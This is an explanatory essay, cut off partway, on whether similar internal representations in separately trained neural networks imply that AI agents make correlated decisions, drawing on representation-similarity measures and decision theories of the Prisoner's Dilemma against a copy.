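# Whether Representational Convergence Across Neural Networks Implies Correlated Decisions

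## Representations, decisions and the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the same inputs in similar ways. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units until the network does a task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Researchers have found similar representations among image models since the mid-2010s and among language models more recently. Huh, Cheung and colleagues conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

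A separate, older literature, mostly philosophical, deals with agents whose choices are correlated although neither choice causes the other. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma played by two people who think exactly alike. Together, the two literatures suggest that if AI systems come to represent the world alike, they may also decide alike, in which case one system's decision would be evidence about the other's. Whether this inference holds depends on what "alike" means for representations and for decisions, so assessing it requires definitions from both literatures.

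### What a representation is, and how to compare two of them

When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer takes a numerical value, called its activation. The vector of these values is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Vectors from the same network are easy to compare. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes a language model in which the vector for "dog" is closer to those for "pet" and "furry" than to the one for "molasses".

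Comparing representations directly, neuron by neuron, makes no sense between two networks. Training usually starts from random connection strengths, so nothing ties the twelfth neuron of one network to the twelfth neuron of another, and the two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. A deeper difficulty is that the numbers in a representation can change without changing what the network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that one can rotate all the vectors in a layer, apply the reverse rotation to the weights that act on them, and leave the network's output exactly as it was.

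A toy case shows the problem and the usual way round it. Suppose three tiny networks each represent five animals with two neurons, and the activations are these:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| wolf | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| cat | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| lynx | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| jellyfish | (−4, 0) | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) |

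In network A, the first neuron separates the mammals from the jellyfish, and the second separates the dog family from the cat family. Network B is network A rotated by 90 degrees. Each animal's vector in A is at right angles to its vector in B, so someone comparing the raw vectors would wrongly conclude that the two networks have nothing in common. Network C does differ from A, because its second neuron separates tame animals from wild ones.

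Kornblith and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then comparing the results across networks. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine, calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities". Suppose the measure is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. In network A, dog and wolf score 2, dog and cat score 0, and dog and jellyfish score −4. Network B gives the same three scores because rotating the vectors doesn't change their dot products. In network C, the first two scores are swapped.

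Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, turns the comparison into a single score. Let $K$ be the table of all pairwise dot products in one network and $L$ the corresponding table in the other. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K\bar L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K\bar K)\;\mathrm{tr}(\bar L\bar L)}}$$

The bars mean that each neuron's average activation has been subtracted, so a constant offset has no effect. The numerator is the sum of the products from multiplying the two tables cell by cell, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets CKA geometrically as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each table as one long vector. Rotating a network's vectors, or stretching them all by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged.

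In the toy case the averages are already zero. Networks A and B score 416/416, or 1, as they should. Networks A and C score 400/416, or 0.96, even though they sort the four mammals along unrelated lines. The score is this high because cells involving the jellyfish contribute 384 of the 400 in the numerator. Removing the jellyfish and recomputing the averages lowers the CKA between A and C to 0.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input, one finds the $k$ inputs whose vectors lie closest to it in each network, counts how many the two lists share, divides by $k$, and averages over all inputs. With $k=1$, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in network A and the cat in network C, and the other three mammals also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks. The jellyfish is equally far from all four mammals in both networks, so even if one counts that tie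 as a match, the score is only 0.2. Huh and colleagues, who used ten neighbours among roughly a thousand inputs, preferred this kind of measure because the exact similarity of unrelated things (their example is an orange and Bill Gates) may not matter much. The toy networks show that calling representations "similar" means little without specifying the measure and the list of inputs, though they do not show which measure is better.

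The procedure for real language models is similar but longer. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) fed the same thousand passages of general text to 23 models whose weights are public. They recorded each layer's activations at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) of each passage. For each pair of models, they computed CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then averaged the results. The scores ran from 0.106, for two Gemma models of different sizes, to 0.92, for the model phi-4 paired with itself. Even a model paired with itself scores below 1 because the average includes comparisons between its early and late layers. When Potter and colleagues instead matched each layer with its best counterpart, identical models scored 1 and the Gemma pair 0.288. They also related the scores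 to how well pairs of models cooperate in games, which is one reason the link between representations and decisions is now an empirical question as well as a philosophical one.

### World model, goals and decision procedure

An agent's choice depends on its goals and decision procedure as well as on how it represents the world. Its world model covers how things are and what would follow from each available action. Its goals determine which outcomes it prefers, and its decision procedure uses the world model and goals to select an action. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) draws much the same distinctions when it describes a decision function as a set of rules that takes beliefs and goals and selects an action. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) stresses that decision procedures can differ even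 when beliefs and goals are fixed. Philosophers disagree about which action an agent should take even when its beliefs are given as a probability distribution and its objectives as a utility function.

The distinction between a language model's world model, its goals and its way of reasoning from goals to actions is an analytical one, since a single set of weights implements all three. It matters here because CKA scores on encyclopedia passages or photographs presumably depend mostly on the world model. The scores could be high for two systems that have different goals or reason differently from goals to actions.

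Such differences often enter late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers then train it on examples of good answers, on ratings of its answers, or on tasks whose results a program can check, which shapes its goals and how it reasons. Two models with nearly the same first stage can therefore become rather different agents. Later training can also shift the representations. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, an image model trained on pictures with captions, aligned less well with language models after further training on image classification.

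### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In a Prisoner's Dilemma two agents each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the following payoffs, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1, which is less than the 2 each would get if both cooperated. The game is played only once, so neither agent can reward or punish the other later.

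Suppose the two players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows that the other is identical. They face the same situation and run the same computation, so they will make the same choice, and the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This scenario is purely hypothetical for humans, but MacDermott and colleagues observe that it is less so for AI systems, because anyone with access to a system's weights can copy them.

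Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its act has no effect on its copy, so it must treat the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability $p$ of cooperation. The expected payoff is $2p$ for cooperating and $3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1$ for defecting. Defecting is better by one unit for every value of $p$, so the agent should defect. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and receive 1.

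Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. Against an exact copy, learning that it had cooperated would mean that the copy had too, for a payoff of 2, and learning that it had defected would mean that the copy had too, for a payoff of 1. EDT therefore recommends cooperation. It lets the probability that the copy cooperates vary with the agent's act, without assuming that the act influences the copy, whereas CDT holds that probability fixed.

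Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but no one could coherently suppose that their answers differ. Similarly, an FDT agent that imagines its procedure returning "defect" must imagine the copy's procedure returning "defect" too, so it compares a payoff of 1 for mutual defection with 2 for mutual cooperation.

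The three theories differ formally in one place only. Write $V$ for the payoff and $a$ for an act:

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Cooperate | Defect | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $E(V \mid do(\text{act}=a))$ | $2p$ | $2p+1$ | defects |
| EDT | $E(V \mid \text{act}=a)$ | 2 | 1 | cooperates |
| FDT | $E(V \mid do(\text{output of procedure}=a))$ | 2 | 1 | cooperates |

The bar stands for ordinary conditioning, which means supposing one learns that the act is $a$ and updating every probability this information affects. The operator $do$ stands for an intervention, which sets the variable to $a$ directly and changes only what is downstream of it. CDT intervenes on the agent's own physical act, and the copy's act is not downstream of that. Both agents' acts are downstream of what FDT intervenes on, which is the more abstract result of a computation.

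David Lewis, who defended the causal view, accepted that one prisoner's choice can be evidence of the other's but denied that this matters to what is rational. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he held that defecting is rational however alike the prisoners are and however sure they are of deciding alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects what the other does. The opposing view is attractive because agents who follow it end up with more. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a programmer writing a single algorithm for both copies to run should not write one that defects, although a programmer who could alter one agent after the copying would do well to make it defect.

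Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that is not an exact copy but takes the same action as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. If the agent bases its expectations on its own action, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the probability of matching exceeds 75%. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) similarly extends FDT to partial correlation. If two decision functions are only 80% correlated, an FDT agent that considers cooperating assigns its opponent an 80% chance of cooperating too. The FDT agent defects against an agent that does not share its decision function at all, such as a CDT agent.

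This all depends on what makes one agent a good stand-in for another. Lewis allowed that even a poor replica may have some predictive power, and that a replica could be a scale model or a pattern of bits in a computer. He required a perfect replica to match him "in the respects relevant to my decision". If two networks have similar activations for dogs and jellyfish, that similarity may or may not be relevant to what they decide.

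### The inference in four steps

Spelled out, the argument from convergent representations to linked decisions runs through four claims. A gap can open at any of them.

1. *The representations of separately trained networks converge.* This is a claim about measurements, and networks A and C show how much can hang on them: one and the same pair scores 0.96 on CKA and at most 0.2 on mutual nearest neighbours.

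2. *So the networks' outputs are alike.* Output similarity is how often two models give the same answer or action; the machine-learning literature often calls it functional similarity. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that similar-looking representations can yield different outputs and that similar outputs can come from different representations. The layers that follow may use the same geometry differently. The inference is safer in reverse: if two models' outputs differ markedly, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the gap.

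3. *So their choices in this particular decision are alike.* Output similarity is usually an average over many questions, and a dilemma is a single question on which goals and decision procedures may pull apart. Take two agents with the same world model, one of which cares about its own payoff while the other cares about the sum of both payoffs. The second agent gets 4 or 3 by cooperating and 3 or 2 by defecting, so it cooperates whatever it expects of its opponent. The first, if it follows CDT, defects whatever it expects. Nor do shared goals close the gap, since a CDT agent and an EDT agent that each want only their own payoff, and that each believe they face a copy, choose differently.

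4. *So one agent's choice is evidence about the other's, or settles it.* Frequent agreement is not enough for this. Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability 0.9, independently of one another. They choose the same action 82% of the time, which is a high agreement rate. But the chance that the second cooperates is 0.9 whether the first cooperates or defects, so the dependence between them (the difference between those two probabilities) is zero, and the first agent loses a unit by cooperating on any of the three theories.

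The wording of the fourth claim also involves a choice between decision theories. "Evidence" is the term used in evidential decision theory, where a correlation can count whatever its cause, including shared training data. "Settles" is FDT's term and requires more than correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Their colours match, but buying a green calculator in one city would not have changed the colour of the one in the other. An FDT agent therefore needs to know which facts about its opponent depend on the output of its own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call working this out from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The answer is clear for an exact copy, but not for a network with different weights and a CKA of 0.8.

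## The case that converging representations make decisions correlated

No single publication seems to argue all the way from converging representations to correlated choices. Making the full argument requires combining separate work in machine learning and decision theory, and separately defending the claim that connects them, that similar agents will choose alike in a particular decision.

### Why representations might converge

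Huh and colleagues start from the idea that all training data come from one world. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing the scene are two projections of the same events. A vision model receives only photographs and a language model only sentences, but a model that captures the statistics of either well enough also captures something about the events behind them. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the models align because they are "both shadows of the same world". The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

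Huh and colleagues give three reasons why training should push models towards the same representation:

- *More tasks.* Fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten, so a model trained on more tasks has fewer solutions open to it. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a great many tasks at once.
- *More capacity.* If one representation is best for the usual training objectives, two small networks may both be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. Two large networks can both get close to it.
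- *A bias towards simplicity.* A very large network could fit its data in countless convoluted ways. In practice deep networks tend to find simple fits, even without an explicit penalty on complexity, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that this tendency grows with size.

They also describe mathematically where the convergence might end. Imagine a world of discrete events, each of which has a picture and a word. A learner sees pairs of observations and tries to tell the pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation $x$ a vector $f(x)$ and treats a high dot product as a sign that two observations belong together. For the best possible learner of this kind,

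$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

Here $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that a nearby pair consists of $x_a$ and $x_b$, the denominator contains the probability of each on its own, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information of the pair. Suppose dogs make up 10% of observations and leashes 5%. If the two were unrelated, 0.5% of nearby pairs would have a dog in first place and a leash in second. If 2% of pairs do, the pair is four times as common as it would be by chance, and its pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.4.

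Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one word, and no two events share either. Pictures of dogs and leashes then appear together exactly as often as the words "dog" and "leash" do, so the vision learner and the language learner arrive at the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. CKA compares these tables and removes the constant, so the two networks would score 1 even though neither was trained on the other's kind of data.

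Real learners and data are messier, and Huh and colleagues offer this only as one candidate for the endpoint. They tested it on colours. They measured which colours tend to occur near one another in the pixels of small photographs, then arranged the colours so that frequent neighbours lay close together. This arrangement roughly matched a standard map of how humans perceive colour, as did one extracted from language models' vectors for 20 colour words.

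### How well the hypothesis has fared

If fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, then models that can do more tasks should have more similar representations. Huh and colleagues sorted 78 vision models by how many of 19 image tasks each could solve, and found that the more capable models had more similar representations, while those of the weak models varied.

In their better-known test, Huh and colleagues compared five vision models with 11 language models, by Quanta Magazine's count. They fed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models. For each item, they compared the ten nearest pictures with the ten nearest captions, and they kept the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, whose training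 had included captions, aligned best.

The scores reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. That is well above the roughly 1% overlap expected between two lists of ten drawn at random from 1,023 candidates, but picking the best pair of layers raises the score even for unrelated networks, so the raw figures need recalibrating. Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with major differences left to explain. When they used CKA instead, they saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. The trend became clearer as they looked at fewer neighbours, which suggests that the models' representations are more alike in which items lie close together than in their overall layout.

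"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists other limits too. The derivation needs observations that lose no information. A caption leaves out most of a picture, though more detailed captions did improve the alignment, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Robotics had not shown the same convergence. A system built for one narrow purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Some of the convergence may also come from researchers, who often want systems that resemble human thinkers and who favour designs that suit the available hardware. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the paper's four authors, also objected in Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most data.

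Researchers have also found shared structure between models without using paired examples. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched the geometry of a vision model to that of a language model this way. The resulting classifier put 51.1% of images in the correct category out of ten, compared with 10% for guessing. According to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data ...*, MIT researchers compared 59 scientific models and found that they converged on similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes much the same pattern in seven independently developed models of how atoms interact.

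Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure is real but reject the Platonic reading of it. All the data come from humans on Earth, so models may be converging on a human picture of the world. Even if so, two systems that share this picture could make linked choices because of it. The dispute would matter more for agents with no common history, such as the distant civilisations that Caspar Oesterheld considers in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

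### From a shared picture to a shared choice

Outside games, agents rarely receive a list of options. They have to use their world models to work out what they could do, what would result and which features of the situation matter. Two agents that divide up a situation in the same way will consider much the same options and expect much the same results. If they also want the same things and are both competent planners, they may disagree little about what to do.

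Suppose two agents have the same goals and each picks the act with the highest expected value. Let $V_1(a)$ and $V_2(a)$ be the values they expect from an act $a$, and suppose their world models are similar enough that these estimates never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If the first agent values one act more than $2\varepsilon$ above every alternative, the second agent must choose that act too, because it values the act at most $\varepsilon$ lower than the first agent does and any alternative at most $\varepsilon$ higher.

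Suppose two agents each choose a delivery route, and their estimates of each road's value differ by at most $\varepsilon = 1.5$. If the first values the motorway at 10 and the next-best road at 6, the second values the motorway at 8.5 or more and the other road at 7.5 or less, so both take the motorway. But if the first values the next-best road at 8, the second may prefer that road. As two world models converge, $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and so does the range of cases in which the agents can choose differently.

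Similar representations could also matter when no act is clearly best. In the previous section's toy example, network A put the dog closest to the wolf and network C put it closest to the cat. Suppose two agents that cannot communicate must each name the animal that goes best with the dog, and win a prize only if they name the same one. They have almost nothing to go on except how they represent the animals. An agent that relied on network A, or on its rotated version, network B, would say "wolf". An agent that relied on network C would say "cat" and miss the prize if its partner relied on A or B. Potter and colleagues began from a related hypothesis, that models with more similar representations would be better at predicting each other.

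An agent that reasons causally defects in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and current language models mostly do the same. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, and all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the standard game. Their choices match, as the argument predicts, but both players end up worse off than if both had cooperated. This correlation supports cooperation only if each agent takes its similarity to the other into account.

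Decision theorists have mostly started from similarity between agents. Oesterheld describes the view that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, an idea Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. The reason, according to a blog post from the Foundational Research Institute, is that agents who reason in much the same way will probably reach the same answer when they face the same problem. The post extends this to agents with different values by assuming that an agent's values have little effect on how it reaches decisions.

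These arguments assume that agents reason similarly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to explaining why they might. Agents may have been made in the same way, as when two AI systems are copies of one base model, or they may have developed "convergent solutions" to similar tasks without a common origin. The paper then describes an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else in its world. Such an agent can learn about others from its own actions, so its decision to cooperate counts as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. However, the paper defines similarity as information shared between the agents' policies and does not derive it from similar representations.

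An advocate can try to fill that gap with the three pressures that Huh and colleagues describe. If few representations suit a very wide range of tasks, perhaps few ways of turning a representation into a choice suit them too, and perhaps large networks with a bias towards simplicity will find the same ones. Huh and colleagues do not claim this, but it is a reasonable conjecture for the kinds of choice that training often rewards. It is much less secure for a one-shot dilemma against a near-copy, because few training tasks resemble that dilemma and an agent could choose either way in it without doing worse at anything else.

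### Convergence in models that predict the results of actions

Evidence from image and text models bears only indirectly on choice, because recognising a dog is a different task from choosing what to do. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict what happens after a given action. Each system had an encoder and a predictor. The encoder, which other researchers had trained and Li and colleagues left unchanged, turned video frames into vectors. The six-layer predictor learned to predict the vectors for the next frame from the vectors for recent frames and the actions performed.

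Li and colleagues trained predictors on seven encoders in five simulated environments, including a maze, a pushing task and a rope. Four of the encoders were versions of DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The others were SigLIP, which learns from images with captions, MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and ResNet, which has a different, older architecture. They used mutual nearest neighbours to measure how similar each predictor was to the one built on the smallest DINOv2, which they chose as the reference because it was the most consistent at planning well.

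Over ten passes through the training data, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more like the reference in most environments. Similarity was usually lower among predictors after one pass than among their encoders, then often rose as the predictors learned, so the predictors did not simply inherit it. ResNet's predictor stayed far from the rest and was the worst planner in four of the five environments. This would fit the idea that only capable models converge, but Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to architecture. Similarity did not rise steadily with longer training.

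They then tested whether the predictors' parts were interchangeable. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, trained only small adapters to connect them, and measured how often a planner using the hybrid succeeded. The rows where both halves have the same source show the original systems.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in the maze | Success in the wall task |
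|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP | SigLIP | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE | MAE | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

All the hybrids work fairly well in the maze. In the wall task, where the agent has to get past a wall, hybrids of the two stronger planners lose about a quarter to a third of their success, and those that begin with MAE fail almost completely. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to MAE's weakness at that task, since an adapter cannot supply information that the earlier layers never extracted.

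This is the most relevant of the convergence studies to the argument because its representations concern the consequences of actions. But the predictors all had the same basic design and learned the same environments. The planner's goal was also set from outside, so the experiment could not show whether systems with similar predictors would develop similar goals. The success rate measures only whether the planner reached its goal, which two systems can do by different routes.

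### Outputs that already coincide

Evidence that different language models give similar answers is easier to come by. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and asked how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

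| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture. Even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This is what one would expect if capable models were converging on the same picture of the world, errors included, and Kim and colleagues cite work on shared representations as a possible mechanism. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two people with nothing special in common would pick the same ones fairly often on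 a test.

Different models can give similar responses even to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per model to each request. They converted each response to a vector and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight of 25 models.

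These numbers look less striking beside a fair comparison. Randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests, and Jiang and colleagues note that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between responses that express different ideas in answer to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues report between models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also calculated that about 22 models would appear among the top 50 if it made no difference which model wrote a response, so eight indicates only partial mixing.

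Some evidence of concentration avoids this criticism because it does not depend on angles between vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the content of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90.2% compared time to a river. Two of these models would therefore usually succeed if they had to match each other's metaphor without communicating. This does not show that the models are unusually alike, because nobody has collected a comparable set of human answers, and humans have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

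### From matching choices to evidence

Of the four steps, this work best supports the first, though the size of the effect is still disputed. For the second step, it shows that models often give similar outputs, but none of these output studies measured the representations of the models they compared. Shared training data could have produced the similar answers and the similar representations separately.

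A task that resembles a real decision provides some support for the third step. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well 60 applicants suited 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had each picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, compared with about 20% in the simulation. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible screener would reject, but the models also tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction. Firms that use different models can therefore make the same choice much of the time. However, all the models had the same instructions, so the simulation assumes the shared goals that the argument requires.

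None of these studies measures dependence, so the fourth step still rests on theory. When one firm in the hiring simulation rejects an applicant, another is more likely to do the same, largely because both respond to the same application. Someone who had read the application and knew how such models rate people would learn little more about the second firm's decision from the first rejection. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma similarly already know the payoffs, so one player's choice is evidence only if it reveals something still uncertain about the other.

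The account that Meulemans and colleagues give suggests that an agent could be uncertain about how agents of its kind respond to this kind of problem. Suppose an agent is sure that it and its opponent share the same tendency to cooperate, but thinks it equally likely that this tendency is 90% or 10%. If it finds itself cooperating, it should become 90% confident that the tendency is 90%, which puts the chance that the other cooperates at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it finds itself defecting, the same calculation gives 18%. The dependence is the difference between the two, 0.64. With the payoffs used earlier, an evidential reasoner then expects 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting, so it cooperates, even though only their common tendency connects the two agents. If it had known the tendency from the start, the dependence would have been zero, as in the earlier example of two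 agents that each cooperate 90% of the time.

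## The case that only a shared decision procedure matters

The last example suggests a rival view, that only the connection between the two agents' choices matters. An agent deciding whether to cooperate should ask what its own choice would reveal or settle about the other agent's choice. Similar representations, similar knowledge and even a long record of similar behaviour matter only if they bear on that question.

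### How strong the tie must be

Let $q_C$ be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this agent cooperates, and $q_D$ the probability that it cooperates given that this agent defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an evidential reasoner expects

$$\text{cooperate: } 2q_C \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 3q_D + (1-q_D) = 1 + 2q_D$$

It should therefore cooperate when

$$q_C - q_D > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

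The left-hand side is the dependence between the two choices. It equals 1 against an exact copy and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 against the opponent that Soares and Fallenstein describe, which matches the agent's act 90% of the time whatever the agent does.

The threshold of one half comes from the payoffs, so a dependence too weak to affect the decision in one dilemma can settle it in another. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) uses a family of dilemmas in which mutual cooperation pays $G$, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets $G+1$ and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The same derivation gives a threshold of $1/G$ for these dilemmas. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, mutual cooperation pays a million dollars and mutual defection a thousand, so $G$ is 1,000 and a dependence of just over 0.001 is enough.

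The agreement rate is a poor guide to dependence. Compare two agents that are each known to cooperate 90% of the time, independently, with the pair from the earlier example, whose common tendency is equally likely to be 90% or 10%:

| | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Agreement rate | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency known to be 90% | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 82% | 0 |
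| Tendency either 90% or 10% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 82% | 0.64 |

An evidential reasoner should defect in the first pair and cooperate in the second. Someone who only counted matches across many such pairs could not tell the two kinds apart.

A pair that agrees less often can have more reason to cooperate. Suppose the other agent cooperates 60% of the time when this one cooperates, and never when this one defects. If this agent cooperates 90% of the time, the two agree in only 64% of cases. But the dependence is 0.6, and cooperating is worth 1.2, while defecting is worth 1.

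### Superrationality

The condition specifies how strong a tie must be but not where it would come from. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, looked for the source in reasoning itself. He had sent twenty friends a letter asking each to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect. Each person's choice would apply in a pairing with each of the nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid both players $3 and mutual defection paid both $1. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each person would therefore receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

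Hofstadter compared two reasons why one player's choice might be evidence about the others' choices. The first is that similar pressures act on similar people, which is why two counties at opposite ends of the United States may vote alike for decades. This kind of similarity justifies forecasts, such as guessing the final tally from the early replies. The second is stricter and applies when a problem has only one correct answer. Students in both counties will get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Hofstadter thought the dilemma was like the division problem. If reasoning alone determines an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, so the players need only ask which common answer is better. He called players who reason this way superrational.

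Most of Hofstadter's friends defected, including five of the first seven whose replies he reports. Dorothy Denning defected and her husband Peter cooperated, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted. Chris Morgan cooperated because of a coin flip. His move matched Peter Denning's, but a coin flip gives no information about how anyone else will reason. The twenty players were bright, had a friend in common, and understood the game in much the same way, but that was not enough to make them decide alike.

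Hofstadter could reply that these players were not superrational. Senci and Tohmé (2021) stress in *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry and its Application to Superrationality* that, on his definition, nobody can be superrational alone. Each member of the group must rely on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone else's rationality, and so on. The relevant similarity is therefore a relation between reasoners, and a player who meets every other condition has no reason to cooperate with someone outside the group.

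Even then, shared reasoning guarantees only that the players' choices match. Senci and Tohmé compare superrationality with the economist John Harsanyi's doctrine that players who all know one another to be rational will reason in the same uniquely rational way. Harsanyi's players all defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and for the same reason. Superrationality reaches cooperation by adding that a rational solution must not leave everyone worse off than some other outcome would. Players must also be unable to ask what they would gain by departing from the common answer while the others kept to it. Senci and Tohmé suggest that a player who cannot ask that question may lack agency.

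One definition of similarity concerns players' positions in a game. Two players are similar if swapping their names and relabelling their actions accordingly leaves the payoffs unchanged. For example, two space travellers want to meet but prefer different planets. They make corresponding choices when each heads for their own preferred planet, which sends them to different places. Whether two choices are "the same" thus depends on how the options are described. This complication is easy to miss in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players' actions have identical labels.

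### Shared computation and the trouble with near-copies

Functional decision theory makes Hofstadter's arithmetic analogy nearly literal. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The two calculators described earlier would have to agree even if their internal designs differed because humans had built one and aliens the other. The second system could also be someone predicting what an agent will do, rather than another agent in the same position. The predictor may use a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper, and an accurate prediction still depends on the agent's decision function.

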